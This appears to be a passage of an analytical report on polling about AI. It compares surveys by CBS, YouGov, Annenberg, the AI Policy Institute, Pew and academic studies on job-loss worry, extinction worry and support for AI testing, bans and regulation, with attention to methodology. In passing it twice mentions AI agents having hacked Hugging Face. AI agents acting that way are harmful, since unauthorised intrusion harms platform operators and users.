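|---|---|
| AI will decrease the total number of US jobs | 64% |
| Concerned about AI costing them their job, hours or pay (employed people) | 36% |
| AI should be more regulated | 75% |
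| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |

YouGov's tables break down the answers on regulation by demographic and political group, but not by worry about jobs. With each respondent's answers, an analyst could compare how well worry about job losses nationally and worry about one's own job predict support for regulation, and check whether either still predicts it among people equally concerned about extinction. The published policy questions cover only regulation in general and whether Congress should block state AI laws, not testing, licensing or a pause. YouGov withheld the results of another 55 questions, which may include some on these topics.

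A sample of this size would also be too small for some of the comparisons. About 500 of the respondents had jobs, and about 180 of them were concerned about losing work or pay. Even before allowing for weighting, a difference of less than about 9 points between this group and other workers could be chance. Splitting both groups again by concern about extinction would make the results even less reliable. CBS's samples are about twice as large, so its polls are better suited to these comparisons.

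Annenberg's survey has a different advantage, because the center reinterviewed 1,241 of the same people, or 93%, in June and July 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). If both rounds asked about job worry and regulation, the center could check whether people who became more worried about their jobs also became more likely to say the government was doing too little. Party and a generally gloomy outlook change slowly, so they would be unlikely to explain such a shift. News that raised both job worry and fear of AI agents could still explain it, and the Hugging Face hack happened midway through the second round.

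## Support for testing and bans, compared with job worry, by age and party

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked about safety rules far more specifically than CBS News did. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and found that 71% supported and 13% opposed a bill that would make companies test the most powerful AI models for safety before release (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

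The institute did not ask whether AI would eliminate jobs. Jobs come up only in a question about data centers, where worker retraining is one of several protections offered. No one can therefore cross-tabulate job worry with support for testing in this poll. The only way to connect the two is to check whether groups that worry more about jobs in other polls, such as a party or an age group, also support safety rules more in this one.

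The AI Policy Institute advocates AI regulation. In its 2023 launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it said it planned to use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also planned to focus on catastrophic risks because much of the public discussion was already about jobs, which may be why its 2026 questionnaire left out job loss. In its favor, the institute published the wording of every question, and most of its policy questions gave an argument for regulation and one against it.

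### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two options in most of its policy questions. The table gives the share who chose the first option in each pair or, for the bill, the share who supported it. The age figures come from the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
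| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% | 46% | 83% |
| Review like that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% | 53% | 79% |
| Required government review, over voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% | 50% | 74% |
| Mandatory safety standards, over a ban | 66% | 64% | 69% | 60% | 68% |
| A ban, over no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 64% | 74% |

These rules differ in strength. Under the testing bill, companies would run the tests themselves, and the institute did not tell respondents what would happen to a model that failed. This bill is weaker than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would send models through a federal program. The drug comparison, which respondents backed by 68% to 20%, comes closest to licensing, since regulators can refuse to approve a drug. The "ban" was a conditional pause that would outlaw building systems more powerful than today's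 until further research proved them safe.

Support for that ban depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17% but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, although the institute described the ban in almost identical words both times. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over standards, and they made up most of those who chose it over no regulation.

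Voters also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. Together, the three pairings show roughly what people would choose if offered all three options. At least 44% chose standards in both pairings that included them (78 + 66 − 100). At most 21% can have preferred the ban to both alternatives, and at most 8% can have preferred no regulation to both. An advocacy group could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban, but that figure comes from the pairing with no regulation and is three times the largest share who could have ranked a ban first.

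Similarly, 57% of voters wanted to keep new data centers out of their community when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. The guardrails included job protections such as retraining, so some of the 19-point drop may come from job worry. But they also included safety requirements, security standards and transparency rules, and the institute did not test the parts separately.

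Adding a third option can also change the results. In the institute's poll, 62% wanted government-led safety standards and 24% wanted company-led ones. In April, the survey firm Verasight asked a larger sample who should be *primarily responsible* for AI safety and included an independent third party among the choices. Companies came first with 43%, followed by the government with 28% and a third party with 26% (*What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, 2026). The two results are compatible, since someone can hold a carmaker responsible for safe brakes and still want the government to write the braking standard. But an opponent of safety rules could cite Verasight's result as easily as the institute cites its own.

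The order of questions may also have raised support for the testing bill. Earlier in the institute's questionnaire, only 59% supported government testing of AI models for national security risks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) attributes such differences to wording and mentions split-sample experiments, in which different respondents see different versions. But the published tables list at least 1,005 respondents for every policy question, so nearly everyone seems to have answered every version. If respondents answered in the published order, they had read about bioweapons, loss of control and an "off switch" before they reached the testing bill.

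Other pollsters also find support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults surveyed in July backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% backed federal authority to block a risky one. The exact level of support for testing is uncertain, but a majority clearly favors it.

### Democrats, Republicans and the word "government"

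Employed Democrats appear more worried than employed Republicans about losing work to AI. In February and March 2026, 50% of employed Democrats were somewhat or very worried that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Yet support for the institute's testing bill was the same in both parties, at 72%.

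If worry about their own jobs were the main reason people supported testing, Democrats should have supported the bill more than Republicans did, unless something else raised Republican support by about the same amount. Concern about national security could plausibly have done that. The institute told respondents that the tests would check whether "bad actors" could weaponize a model, and that supporters said testing would stop America's adversaries from exploiting unsafe technology. In the same poll, Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to back export controls on AI.

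By contrast, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to prefer the ban to no regulation, about the same as the 18-point gap in worry about their own jobs. This could be because workers want to stop systems that might replace them, or because Democrats dislike the alternative more, since "no regulation" is closer to what many Republicans want from government in general. The AI Policy Institute overlooks the 17-point gap when it calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest one at 11 points.

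The 18-point gap in worry about one's own job may partly reflect the wording of Annenberg's question, which covered reduced hours as well as job loss. A question about job loss alone could produce a different gap.

The party gap was much wider on Annenberg's regulation question than on the testing bill. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Timing can't explain the difference from the institute's poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the gap was still 22 points (80% to 58%) when Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, starting less than a week after the institute finished.

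The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. Annenberg asked people to judge the Trump administration's record, while the institute asked about a new bill. A Republican who trusts the president may think his administration has done about enough and still support a testing requirement. Annenberg's respondents clearly judged AI policy partly by their opinion of Trump. When Annenberg asked whether his 2024 opponent, Kamala Harris, would have handled AI regulation better, 73% of Democrats said yes, compared with 8% of Republicans.

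Trust in government follows the same pattern. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats (Tech Brew, 2025). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats were still the more skeptical party in February 2026.

Answers to two of the institute's own questions support this explanation. Both questions are about government experts checking models before release. When the institute described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats, 65% to 56%. When it compared required with voluntary review and didn't mention what the administration was doing, Democrats were more supportive, 70% to 62%.

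Question wording doesn't explain all of the party difference. In April, Verasight asked how much the government should regulate AI, which doesn't require respondents to judge Trump's record. 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported significant regulation. Only 9% of all respondents wanted minimal regulation, so the parties differ mainly in how much regulation they want. Tradeoffs matter as well. When voters in another April survey had to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China, Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation than Democrats, although more Republicans still wanted it than opposed it (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

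Verasight presents job loss as the one AI issue on which voters agree across party lines. In its survey, 78% agreed that AI will increase unemployment, including 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans. The parties differ in how strongly they want regulation, but since big majorities of both expect higher unemployment, that expectation alone can't explain the difference.

However, the contrast is weaker than it looks. The party gap was 7 points on unemployment and 11 on significant regulation, and that 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Verasight also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement about unemployment, a format that can inflate agreement in both parties. In its June and July survey, Annenberg offered answers from "very positive" to "very negative" and found a wider gap, with 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expecting AI to be bad for employment.

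In Verasight's survey, 78% of people who voted in the 2024 general election expected higher unemployment, the same share as among people who didn't vote. But 59% of the voters wanted significant regulation, compared with 50% of the non-voters. Something other than the expectation of job losses must have produced that difference. Verasight suggests political engagement, though voters also tend to be older.

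### Are young adults more worried or less?

In Pew's surveys, worry about AI has risen fastest among adults under 30. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of this group were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 47% a year earlier and 39% in 2024. The share who expected AI to reduce US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Adults 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses, at 63%.

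In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters aged 18 to 34 were the least supportive of safety rules. Only 50% of them preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. They supported the testing bill by 46% to 32%, while voters aged 65 and over supported it by 83% to 4%.

There is good reason to doubt that the two pollsters reached the same kind of young people. The institute found that 41% of its youngest voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of its oldest, while Pew found 55% and 59%. Together, the polls seem to show that young people are increasingly afraid for jobs but don't want safety rules, while older people are less afraid for jobs but do want the rules. That conclusion depends on the two samples of young people being alike.

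Other surveys from probability panels found results similar to Pew's or stronger. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of those 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). In Annenberg's June and July survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of the oldest group.

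Some of the conflict comes from differences in the survey questions. An older person may be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to help the country, perhaps through medicine. The age groups also differ, since the institute's youngest group extends to age 34 and includes only likely voters.

On data centers, though, the two polls found opposite age patterns despite asking similar questions at nearly the same time, so different questions are a poor explanation. In June and July, Annenberg found that adults under 30 were the most opposed to new data centers in their area, at 70%, compared with 57% of those 65 and over. In the institute's poll, voters aged 18 to 34 were the least likely to want to keep data centers out when the alternative was no AI rules, at 49%, compared with 65% of the oldest voters.

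Sampling therefore probably explains part of the difference. Pew and Annenberg use probability panels, while the institute recruited volunteers through Cint Exchange, a supplier of online panels. Only 215 of the institute's respondents were under 35, and the margin of error for that group is about 9 points after weighting. The institute says YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the similarity doesn't show that either matches a random sample.

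Careless answers could make young voters look less supportive than they are, because random clicking pushes every option toward an equal share. But random clicking can't explain the whole result on testing. If young voters supported the bill as much as voters overall did (71%), about two thirds of them would have had to click at random among "support", "oppose" and "not sure" to bring support down to 46%. That much random clicking would also have lowered their support for a ban over no regulation to about 43%, but it was 64%, almost the same as among all voters. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

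A May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, selected at random from a national voter file, suggests that some of the age gap on regulation is real (Fox News, 2026). Among voters under 30, 69% said regulating AI was extremely or very urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. When asked what regulation should prioritize, 66% of the younger group and 88% of the older group chose protecting the public over promoting innovation.

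Adults under 30 in Annenberg's survey nevertheless wanted more from the government than Fox's results would suggest. In June and July, 74% of them said it had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of adults 65 and over. The surveys may differ because a person can think the government is doing too little without finding the matter urgent, and because Annenberg included people who aren't registered to vote.

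The probability surveys deserve more weight on worry. Young adults are about as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, and at least as pessimistic about AI in general. The institute's 32-point age gap in concern is probably much too large. Young voters seem somewhat less insistent on regulation than older ones, but the size of the difference is unclear, and only the institute asked them about mandatory tests.

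The oldest voters provide better evidence about job worry than the youngest. Older people vote at high rates and were the most likely to support testing, at 83%, yet only 63% of adults 65 and over told Pew that AI would reduce jobs. If the two polls described the same population, at least 20% of older people would support the testing bill without expecting job losses. Even with a generous allowance for differences between the polls, many older voters must have other reasons for wanting tests.

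### Why group comparisons can't show what individuals think

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people about their own jobs and about regulation in February and March, so comparing their answers doesn't require combining polls. In the table, the worry figures cover only people with jobs, while the regulation figures cover everyone in the group. The worry figures by age were calculated from the center's tables by leaving out people who weren't working.

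| | Worried about own job or hours (employed) | Government has done too little to regulate AI (all) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 33% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48% | 57% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 65% |
| Aged 65+ | 30% | 73% |
| Democrats | 50% | 77% |
| Republicans | 32% | 53% |

Between the parties, the group more worried about jobs wants more regulation. Among age groups, however, the more worried a group is, the less likely its members are to say that the government has done too little. Both comparisons use the same survey respondents, so at least one must be misleading about how individuals' job worry relates to their support for regulation.

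Ecological inference means drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. One crude method is to draw a straight line through the groups and extend it to imaginary groups in which everyone or no one is worried. The four age groups fall almost exactly on a line, which implies that about 11% of worried workers and nearly all unworried ones think the government has done too little. A line through the two parties would put the share of worried workers who think so at 144%, which is impossible.

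The method fails because the groups differ in much more than job worry. Democrats distrust a Republican administration whether or not they fear for their jobs. Age groups differ in how much they use AI, whether they have children at home, and what work they do. Researchers have tested occupation as a predictor of support for regulation in a seven-country experiment. Nearly three quarters of people aged 65 and over were not working, so most of the 73% in that group who wanted more regulation had no job to lose. The gap on regulation between people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over also shrank within months, from 16 points to 6 by June and July.

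Equal support across groups also doesn't show whether job worry and support for testing are related. Support for testing is 72% in both parties, while job worry is 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Both parties would reach 72% if worried and unworried people supported testing equally. They would also reach 72% if testing had the support of 92% of worried people in each party, 52% of unworried Democrats and about 63% of unworried Republicans. In that case, worried people would be more likely than unworried people to support testing, by 40 points among Democrats and about 29 points among Republicans.

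Age-group averages in Annenberg's spring survey could wrongly suggest that pessimism about AI is unrelated to wanting regulation. Adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country (53% to 32%), but slightly less likely to say that the government had done too little (70% to 73%).

A cross-tabulation of individual answers shows that 83% of people who expected AI's effect to be "very negative" said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and bad and 43% of those who expected a "very positive" effect, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Party could account for only about 4 points of the 40-point gap between the "very negative" and "very positive" groups, by a rough estimate from how Democrats and Republicans answered both questions.

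Annenberg could run the same cross-tabulation for worry about respondents' own jobs, which it asked about in the same survey. It can't check whether people who became more worried about their jobs also came to want more regulation, because it dropped the own-job question from the summer round. The most pessimistic respondents to its question about AI's overall effect could have been thinking of mass layoffs, machines beyond human control, or both.

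## Whether job worry and catastrophic-risk worry are one attitude or two

Job worry may predict support for testing or a pause only because the people who have it also fear a catastrophe. Whether it does depends on how often the same people have both worries. If nearly everyone with one worry has the other, a poll that measures job worry in effect measures both. But a campaign about layoffs will reach people with no particular interest in frontier AI if mostly different people have the two worries.

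### Eight concerns on one scale

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The respondents came from a commercial panel that matched census figures for age, gender, education, region and race but did not use random sampling.

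| Possible outcome | Average concern (1–7) | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 | 57% |
| AI-generated calls or messages trick people into giving up personal information | 5.26 | 54% |
| AI threatens a job you trained for and find satisfying | 4.56 | 39% |
| Kindergarten children come to prefer robots to people | 4.47 | 38% |
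| Robots become sentient or conscious | 4.42 | 37% |
| Predictive technology leads to over-policing of some communities | 4.29 | 34% |
| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 | 33% |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 | 30% |

The job question is about people's worry over their own jobs, and none of the other questions is about catastrophe. The question on sentient robots comes closest, but whether an AI system is conscious doesn't determine whether it could help kill a great many people.

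Palm and colleagues averaged the eight answers into a single concern scale and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions that a researcher wants to combine. It is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. When answers to all the questions vary by similar amounts, alpha depends only on the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between pairs of them, *r*:

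α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Solving for the average correlation gives *r* = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α). With eight questions and an alpha of 0.87, that is 0.87 / (8 − 6.09), or about 0.46.

A correlation of 0.46 means people who worry more about one outcome tend to worry more about another, with many exceptions. If answers to two questions followed a bell curve, about 65% of people whose worry was above the median on one question would also be above the median on the other. The figure would be 50% if the two worries were unrelated and 100% if they were identical.

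Alpha is higher than the average correlation because it rises with the number of questions. At the same average correlation, two questions would have an alpha of 0.63 and twenty would have one of 0.94. An alpha of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of people who worry about one thing also worry about another.

Alpha also can't show whether a scale measures one attitude or two. If the eight questions fell into two groups of four, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and only 0.27 between them, alpha would still be 0.87. The correlation between fear for one's job and fear of sentient robots is one of 28 in the average of 0.46, and it could be well above or below that.

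Researchers can look for separate attitudes with factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together. Palm and colleagues did this for five other questions, on whether AI would help or harm jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. They found a single factor, and the alpha of 0.92 implies an average correlation of about 0.70 between answers. So expectations for jobs seem closely tied to opinions of AI in general, which fits the link between job expectations and general pessimism in the CBS polls. But "public safety" could mean crime or car accidents, so these questions don't cover catastrophe either.

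One statement in the survey, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, resembles a testing requirement. Each additional point of agreement, also on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.22 points more concern among people who were alike in party, gender, education, use of AI and several other respects. The statement is easy to agree with and doesn't mention a law. Because the concern scale combines different fears, we also can't tell whether people who feared for their jobs were more likely to agree, or only people who feared fake election videos.

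Neither Republicans nor Democrats differed significantly from other respondents in overall concern, so party affiliation is unlikely to explain why the eight worries are correlated.

### Unemployment and extinction in the same battery

A survey about military AI comes closer to comparing the two worries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report answers from 9,000 people in nine countries, whom Ipsos surveyed through online panels between January and March 2026. To measure how risky people considered AI in general, the researchers reused four statements from earlier studies:

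- AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment.
- As AI takes over more decisions, we risk losing control over our lives.
- AI will allow parties to manipulate voters more successfully.
- Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and Jungherr and colleagues averaged the ratings into a risk index. They asked about AI's benefits separately, because a person can think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. Alpha for the risk index was 0.78 across all nine countries. The table also gives the average correlation that each alpha implies.

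| | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Average agreement, unemployment | Average agreement, existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5.47 | 5.65 |
| United States | 0.81 | 0.52 | 5.23 | 5.59 |
| Italy | 0.81 | 0.52 | 5.10 | 4.85 |
| United Kingdom | 0.78 | 0.47 | 5.36 | 5.60 |
| Spain | 0.78 | 0.47 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Finland | 0.78 | 0.47 | 4.94 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 0.74 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 5.03 |
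| China | 0.73 | 0.40 | 4.67 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 0.71 | 0.38 | 5.29 | 5.33 |

The American alpha is lower than the one Palm and colleagues found, but only because the index has four questions instead of eight. The average correlation is slightly higher, at 0.52, so Americans who expect AI to cause unemployment probably also tend to see it as a threat to humanity. This isn't certain, because the average covers six pairs of statements. The correlation between the statements on unemployment and the threat to humanity could be as low as 0.2 if the other five correlations averaged 0.58, which is plausible for statements as similar as losing control of our lives and AI threatening humanity.

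Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which may also have inflated these figures, since all four statements describe dangers. Ipsos excluded people who rushed, gave the same answer throughout or failed attention checks, but that doesn't remove attentive people with this tendency.

In every country except Italy, people agreed more strongly with the statement about existential threats than with the one about unemployment. The wording probably explains why this seems to contradict the American polls, in which far more people worried about jobs than about extinction. The unemployment statement is about what AI is "likely" to do, while the existential-threat statement is only about what "unchecked" AI "could" do. People can agree with the second statement even if they think extinction is very improbable or expect governments to keep AI in check.

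The survey also suggests that people who consider AI dangerous may not want less of it. People with higher scores on the risk index were slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points on a seven-point scale for each point on the index, after the researchers accounted for perceived benefits, views on military force and other factors. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people see dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. Some respondents may also simply choose high numbers. Confidence in the international order was also positively related to support for military AI, again contrary to the researchers' prediction.

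People who opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions were hardly less supportive of military AI overall, but they were less supportive of weapons that kill without human intervention. Worry about catastrophic risk could similarly have little effect on support for regulating AI in general but a larger effect on support for banning superintelligence.

### Worry about AI and worry about speeding

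Some of the correlation between worries about AI may have little to do with AI. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analyzed how 5,255 members of Pew Research Center's probability panel answered nine questions about AI's risks. They used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The two largest of the four groups were "Concerned Pragmatists", with 43% of adults, and "Extreme Alarm", with 29%.

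Groups that were more concerned about AI also rated driving hazards in their own communities, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. AI has no obvious connection to drunk driving, so part of the pattern must come from a broader tendency to see the world as dangerous, or to tell pollsters that problems are serious.

A general tendency to worry, like distrust of AI companies or pessimism about AI, could make people both more worried about jobs and more supportive of safety rules. Rafe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were more concerned about traffic dangers supported enforcement more strongly. If the survey also asked about an unrelated danger, such as traffic, a regression could partly control for this tendency.

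### What headlines about catastrophe do to other worries

Two worries can be correlated and still respond differently to news. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. It should if, as some critics of the AI safety movement argue, talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes.

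Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

In each experiment, three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

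Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment, three or four would appear confirmed at the usual 5% threshold even if all were false.

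| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
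| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce any rating of immediate risks. The only drop was in the May experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. That difference narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment, and it didn't appear in the larger June experiment, where each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

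These results suggest that worries about AI's immediate and existential risks are related but partly separate. When people saw headlines about catastrophe, their ratings of immediate risks on the five-point scales rose by about two thirds as much as their ratings of existential risks in February and half as much in June, though the June rise in immediate-risk ratings could be chance. If people had only one attitude to AI's dangers, both ratings should have risen by about the same amount. But the worries don't seem entirely separate either, because the headlines clearly raised ratings of immediate risks in February.

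Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis also separated existential from immediate risks. In June, participants in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. But they expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened.

Job loss was among the immediate harms that people considered most pressing, but the reported effects are for immediate harms as a whole, including bias and misinformation. In a photo caption, University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* states that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival." The experiments don't directly establish that much. Participants rated what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, so a retired person might have rated mass layoffs very likely without fearing for a job.

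The experiments also can't rule out distraction among legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result doesn't show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. Congress could neglect layoffs while it debates extinction even if every voter remained equally concerned about both.

Participants read the headlines in 2024, before AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. Headlines about disasters that sounded invented then may affect people differently after a real incident. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the May experiment about their support for AI governance and policies, and made their data public, so other researchers could check whether the headlines that raised fears of catastrophe also raised support for rules.

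### A smaller group inside a larger one

The surveys and experiments best fit the view that most people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI also worry about job loss, while many others worry about job loss alone. People who are uneasy about AI tend to be uneasy about several of its dangers, but it takes less unease to expect layoffs than to expect extinction. The two worries can therefore be correlated even though worry about jobs is far more common.

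Older polls had a similar imbalance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys from several countries, describes job loss as a persistent fear and existential risk as a less widely shared one, with 12% of Americans fearing a catastrophic outcome in one early survey. In 2026, the share of people worried about catastrophic risk depended on the question, with 33% when ABC News asked about a high risk of extinction and 45% when YouGov asked about concern.

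The ABC News toplines alone couldn't show how many people saw a high risk both to jobs and of extinction, but the correlations make a rough estimate possible. If the two views had a correlation of 0.5, close to the American average in the military AI survey, and followed bell curves, the public would divide like this:

| Estimated share of all adults | High risk of extinction | No high risk of extinction | Total |
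|---|---|---|---|
| High risk to many jobs | 28% | 37% | 65% |
| No high risk to many jobs | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Total | 33% | 67% | 100% |

An estimated 85% of people who see a high risk of extinction would also see a high risk to jobs, but only about 43% of those who see a high risk to jobs would see a high risk of extinction. These figures are approximate because they combine surveys with different wording. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the correlation between the two views. About 25% of adults would hold both with a correlation of 0.3, and about 31% with a correlation of 0.7.

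On these figures, a message about jobs would be relevant to most people who fear extinction, while a message about extinction would be relevant to fewer than half of those worried about jobs. The figures don't show whether either message would persuade people, so *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested both kinds directly.

The overlap could also lead a pollster who asked only about jobs to mistake an effect of extinction worry for an effect of job worry. Suppose that seeing a high risk of extinction raises support for a ban on superintelligence by 40 percentage points and that seeing a high risk to jobs has no effect. People who see a high risk to jobs would still be about 12 points more likely than others to support the ban, because 43% of them see a high risk of extinction, compared with 14% of everyone else.

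Including both worries in a regression avoids this mistake. If their correlation is 0.5, researchers need a sample only about a third larger to estimate each effect as precisely as if the worries were unrelated. General risk perception predicted support in the seven-country experiment on AI regulation, but if researchers combine both worries into such a measure, they can't tell which one is responsible.

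## A seven-country experiment on who wants AI regulated and why

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, used one survey to study what kind of AI regulation people want and who wants it most. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was lowest in India (4.77) and highest in China (5.59), and it was 5.40 in the United States.

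Dynata recruited respondents from opt-in panels, which in some of these countries include few people with little education. It gave those people more weight to compensate, so some respondents in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom count as much as 16 or 17 average respondents. This makes the results for those countries less certain than they would be with 2,000 equally weighted respondents.

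### Choosing between two proposals

The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent considered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. For each subject, they read a short introduction covering benefits and concerns, answered questions about how AI would affect them personally, and compared three pairs of proposals. Each proposal had an objective, a body that would develop the rules, and a level at which they would apply. One pair looked like this:

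| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Someone might have picked Proposal 1 because they wanted safety, trusted the government more than companies, or disliked international rules, and we can't tell which from a single choice. But respondents judged 128,151 pairs, and safety appeared about as often with technology firms as with governments. The other features balance out, so a consistent difference between safety and innovation proposals must come from the objective.

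Lundgren and Tallberg report marginal means, which measure how often people chose a proposal when it had a given feature. Since people chose one proposal from each pair, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. The figure was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 points.

That gap understates how often safety beat innovation when the two competed. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so its win rate in those pairs was necessarily 50%. To reach 56% overall, safety must have won about 61% of the pairs in which it faced innovation (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%).

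This is a clear preference, but many respondents can't have held it strongly. They chose Proposal 1 56% of the time regardless of its features, so a proposal's position mattered almost as much as its objective. Random assignment keeps this habit from favoring either objective. Only 61% of respondents passed a check that they had read a question to the end, though the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

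Every proposal was for some kind of regulation, so no one could choose to leave AI unregulated. People mildly supported every combination. The published estimates imply average ratings of about 4.8 for the most popular, safety rules that governments develop internationally, and about 4.5 for the least popular, innovation rules that technology firms develop nationally.

These proposals gave "safety" as an aim but specified no rule to achieve it. They did not mention testing, licensing, a pause or frontier models, and half of the safety proposals left the rules to technology firms. Those rules could be a company's voluntary promises. The experiment shows that people put safety ahead of innovation, but a respondent who always chose safety might still oppose a law that kept an untested model off the market.

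### The results for AI at work

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose proposals with one feature than proposals with its alternative. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero, which means it could be due to chance.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
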